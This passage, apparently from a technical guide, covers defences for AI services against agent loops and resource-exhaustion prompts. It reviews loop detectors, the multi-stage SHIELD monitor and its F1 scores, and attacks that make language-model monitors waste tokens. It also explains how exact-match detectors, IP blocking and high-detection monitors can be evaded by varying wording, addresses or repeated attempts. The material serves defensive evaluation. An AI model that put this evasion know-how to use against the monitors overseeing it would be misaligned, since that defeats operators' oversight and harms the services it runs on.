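Repeating a call and getting the same result gives an agent no new information, and software can detect this without a language model. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if it repeats an earlier call, ignoring spacing and the order of settings, and returns an identical result. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, flags a loop only after this has happened four times in a row.

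Waiting makes sense because repeats are common. On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the software condensed the history to save space. Runs with a repeat failed more often, but many still succeeded.

| Model | Failure rate with a repeat | Failure rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
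| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

If the software had stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro at its first repeat, it would have ended more than half of those runs unnecessarily.

Blocking the repeated call and returning the stored result is gentler but saves little. With this blocking, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, versus 69.8% without it. Average token use rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900 per task, because the model still had to process its history and write each request. Training the model on its own loops worked much better, cutting the share of runs with a repeat from 57.3% to 6.1% and token use to 12,700, with about the same success rate.

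Exact matching is also easy to evade. If the status tool in *OverServe* included the number of updates still waiting, every result would be slightly different. A developer should test the detector with a stub whose "pending" message changes each time. To check for false alarms, the developer should also use a stub that reports "pending" ten times and then finishes, as a slow but healthy job would.

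### SHIELD

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of monitor. The first stage compares a prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks. The second looks for exact fragments of those attacks, which may be hidden in a long, otherwise harmless text. The third asks a language model to judge the prompt, giving it similar attacks from the database as examples.

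If an attack gets past all three and causes an overlong answer, another part of the system runs pieces of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model to find the piece responsible, then adds that piece to the database. For a new type of attack, the system also rewrites the judge's instructions, without retraining any model.

The table shows F1 scores with LLaMA-2 as the protected model. An F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

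| Attack | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS (fluent text, from *Crabs*) | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS (near-random tokens) | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's main advantage is on fluent attacks. On EOGen, the much simpler perplexity filter scored slightly higher.

The paper doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate. The researchers set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged none of the ordinary prompts among 100 validation prompts. Even if all 100 had been ordinary, the true rate could be about 3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 100,000 requests a day. The ordinary prompts came from public test sets in subjects like maths, science and programming, which include few requests for long documents. One set of instructions that SHIELD wrote tells its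 judge to flag any prompt that requests seven or more responses with detailed explanations or examples. A seller who wants ten detailed product descriptions could easily trigger that rule.

The three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues note that catching an attack early avoids the slow third stage. But an ordinary prompt must pass all three, so most customers would wait nearly 1.8 seconds before the model started. An operator could shorten the wait by using the third stage only for new accounts or requests with a high maximum cost.

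### Limits for the monitor itself

A monitor that uses a language model can also be a target of resource exhaustion. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that hostile content could make language models that check agents' actions use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. A cap on the monitor's output limits its token use, but the operator then has to decide how to handle a request if the monitor reaches the cap before giving a verdict.

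Sivaroopan and colleagues recommend setting a tight cap and treating any prompt that reaches it as suspicious. This blocks some legitimate users. Letting the request through instead is reasonable if the monitor only detects waste, because the ordinary limits still apply, but it is much riskier if the monitor is meant to stop an agent from deleting files. SHIELD's learning process needs a budget too, because it deliberately reruns pieces of successful attacks.

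### When the attacker can adapt

Passing a boundary test is good evidence about the route it covers, because the wording of a prompt can't change whether a value of 65 exceeds a limit of 64. Passing a monitor test is weaker evidence, since an attacker can vary the prompt, the account or the timing until an attack gets past the monitor. SHIELD was tested on attacks from earlier papers, which weren't designed to get past it.

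Miao and colleagues ran load tests in which they blocked an attacker's network address. When the attacker had only one address, the average number of running requests fell from 17.4 to 7.4. When the attacker switched between addresses, the average was 19.3, slightly higher than with no blocking.

An attacker who can keep trying may get past even a monitor with a high detection rate. If the monitor catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse the prompt that worked. A more realistic test would give the attacker the monitor's verdicts and a fixed number of attempts, then measure how much computation the undetected attacks use. The tester should repeat the test after each change to the monitor, with new attacks as well as the old ones.
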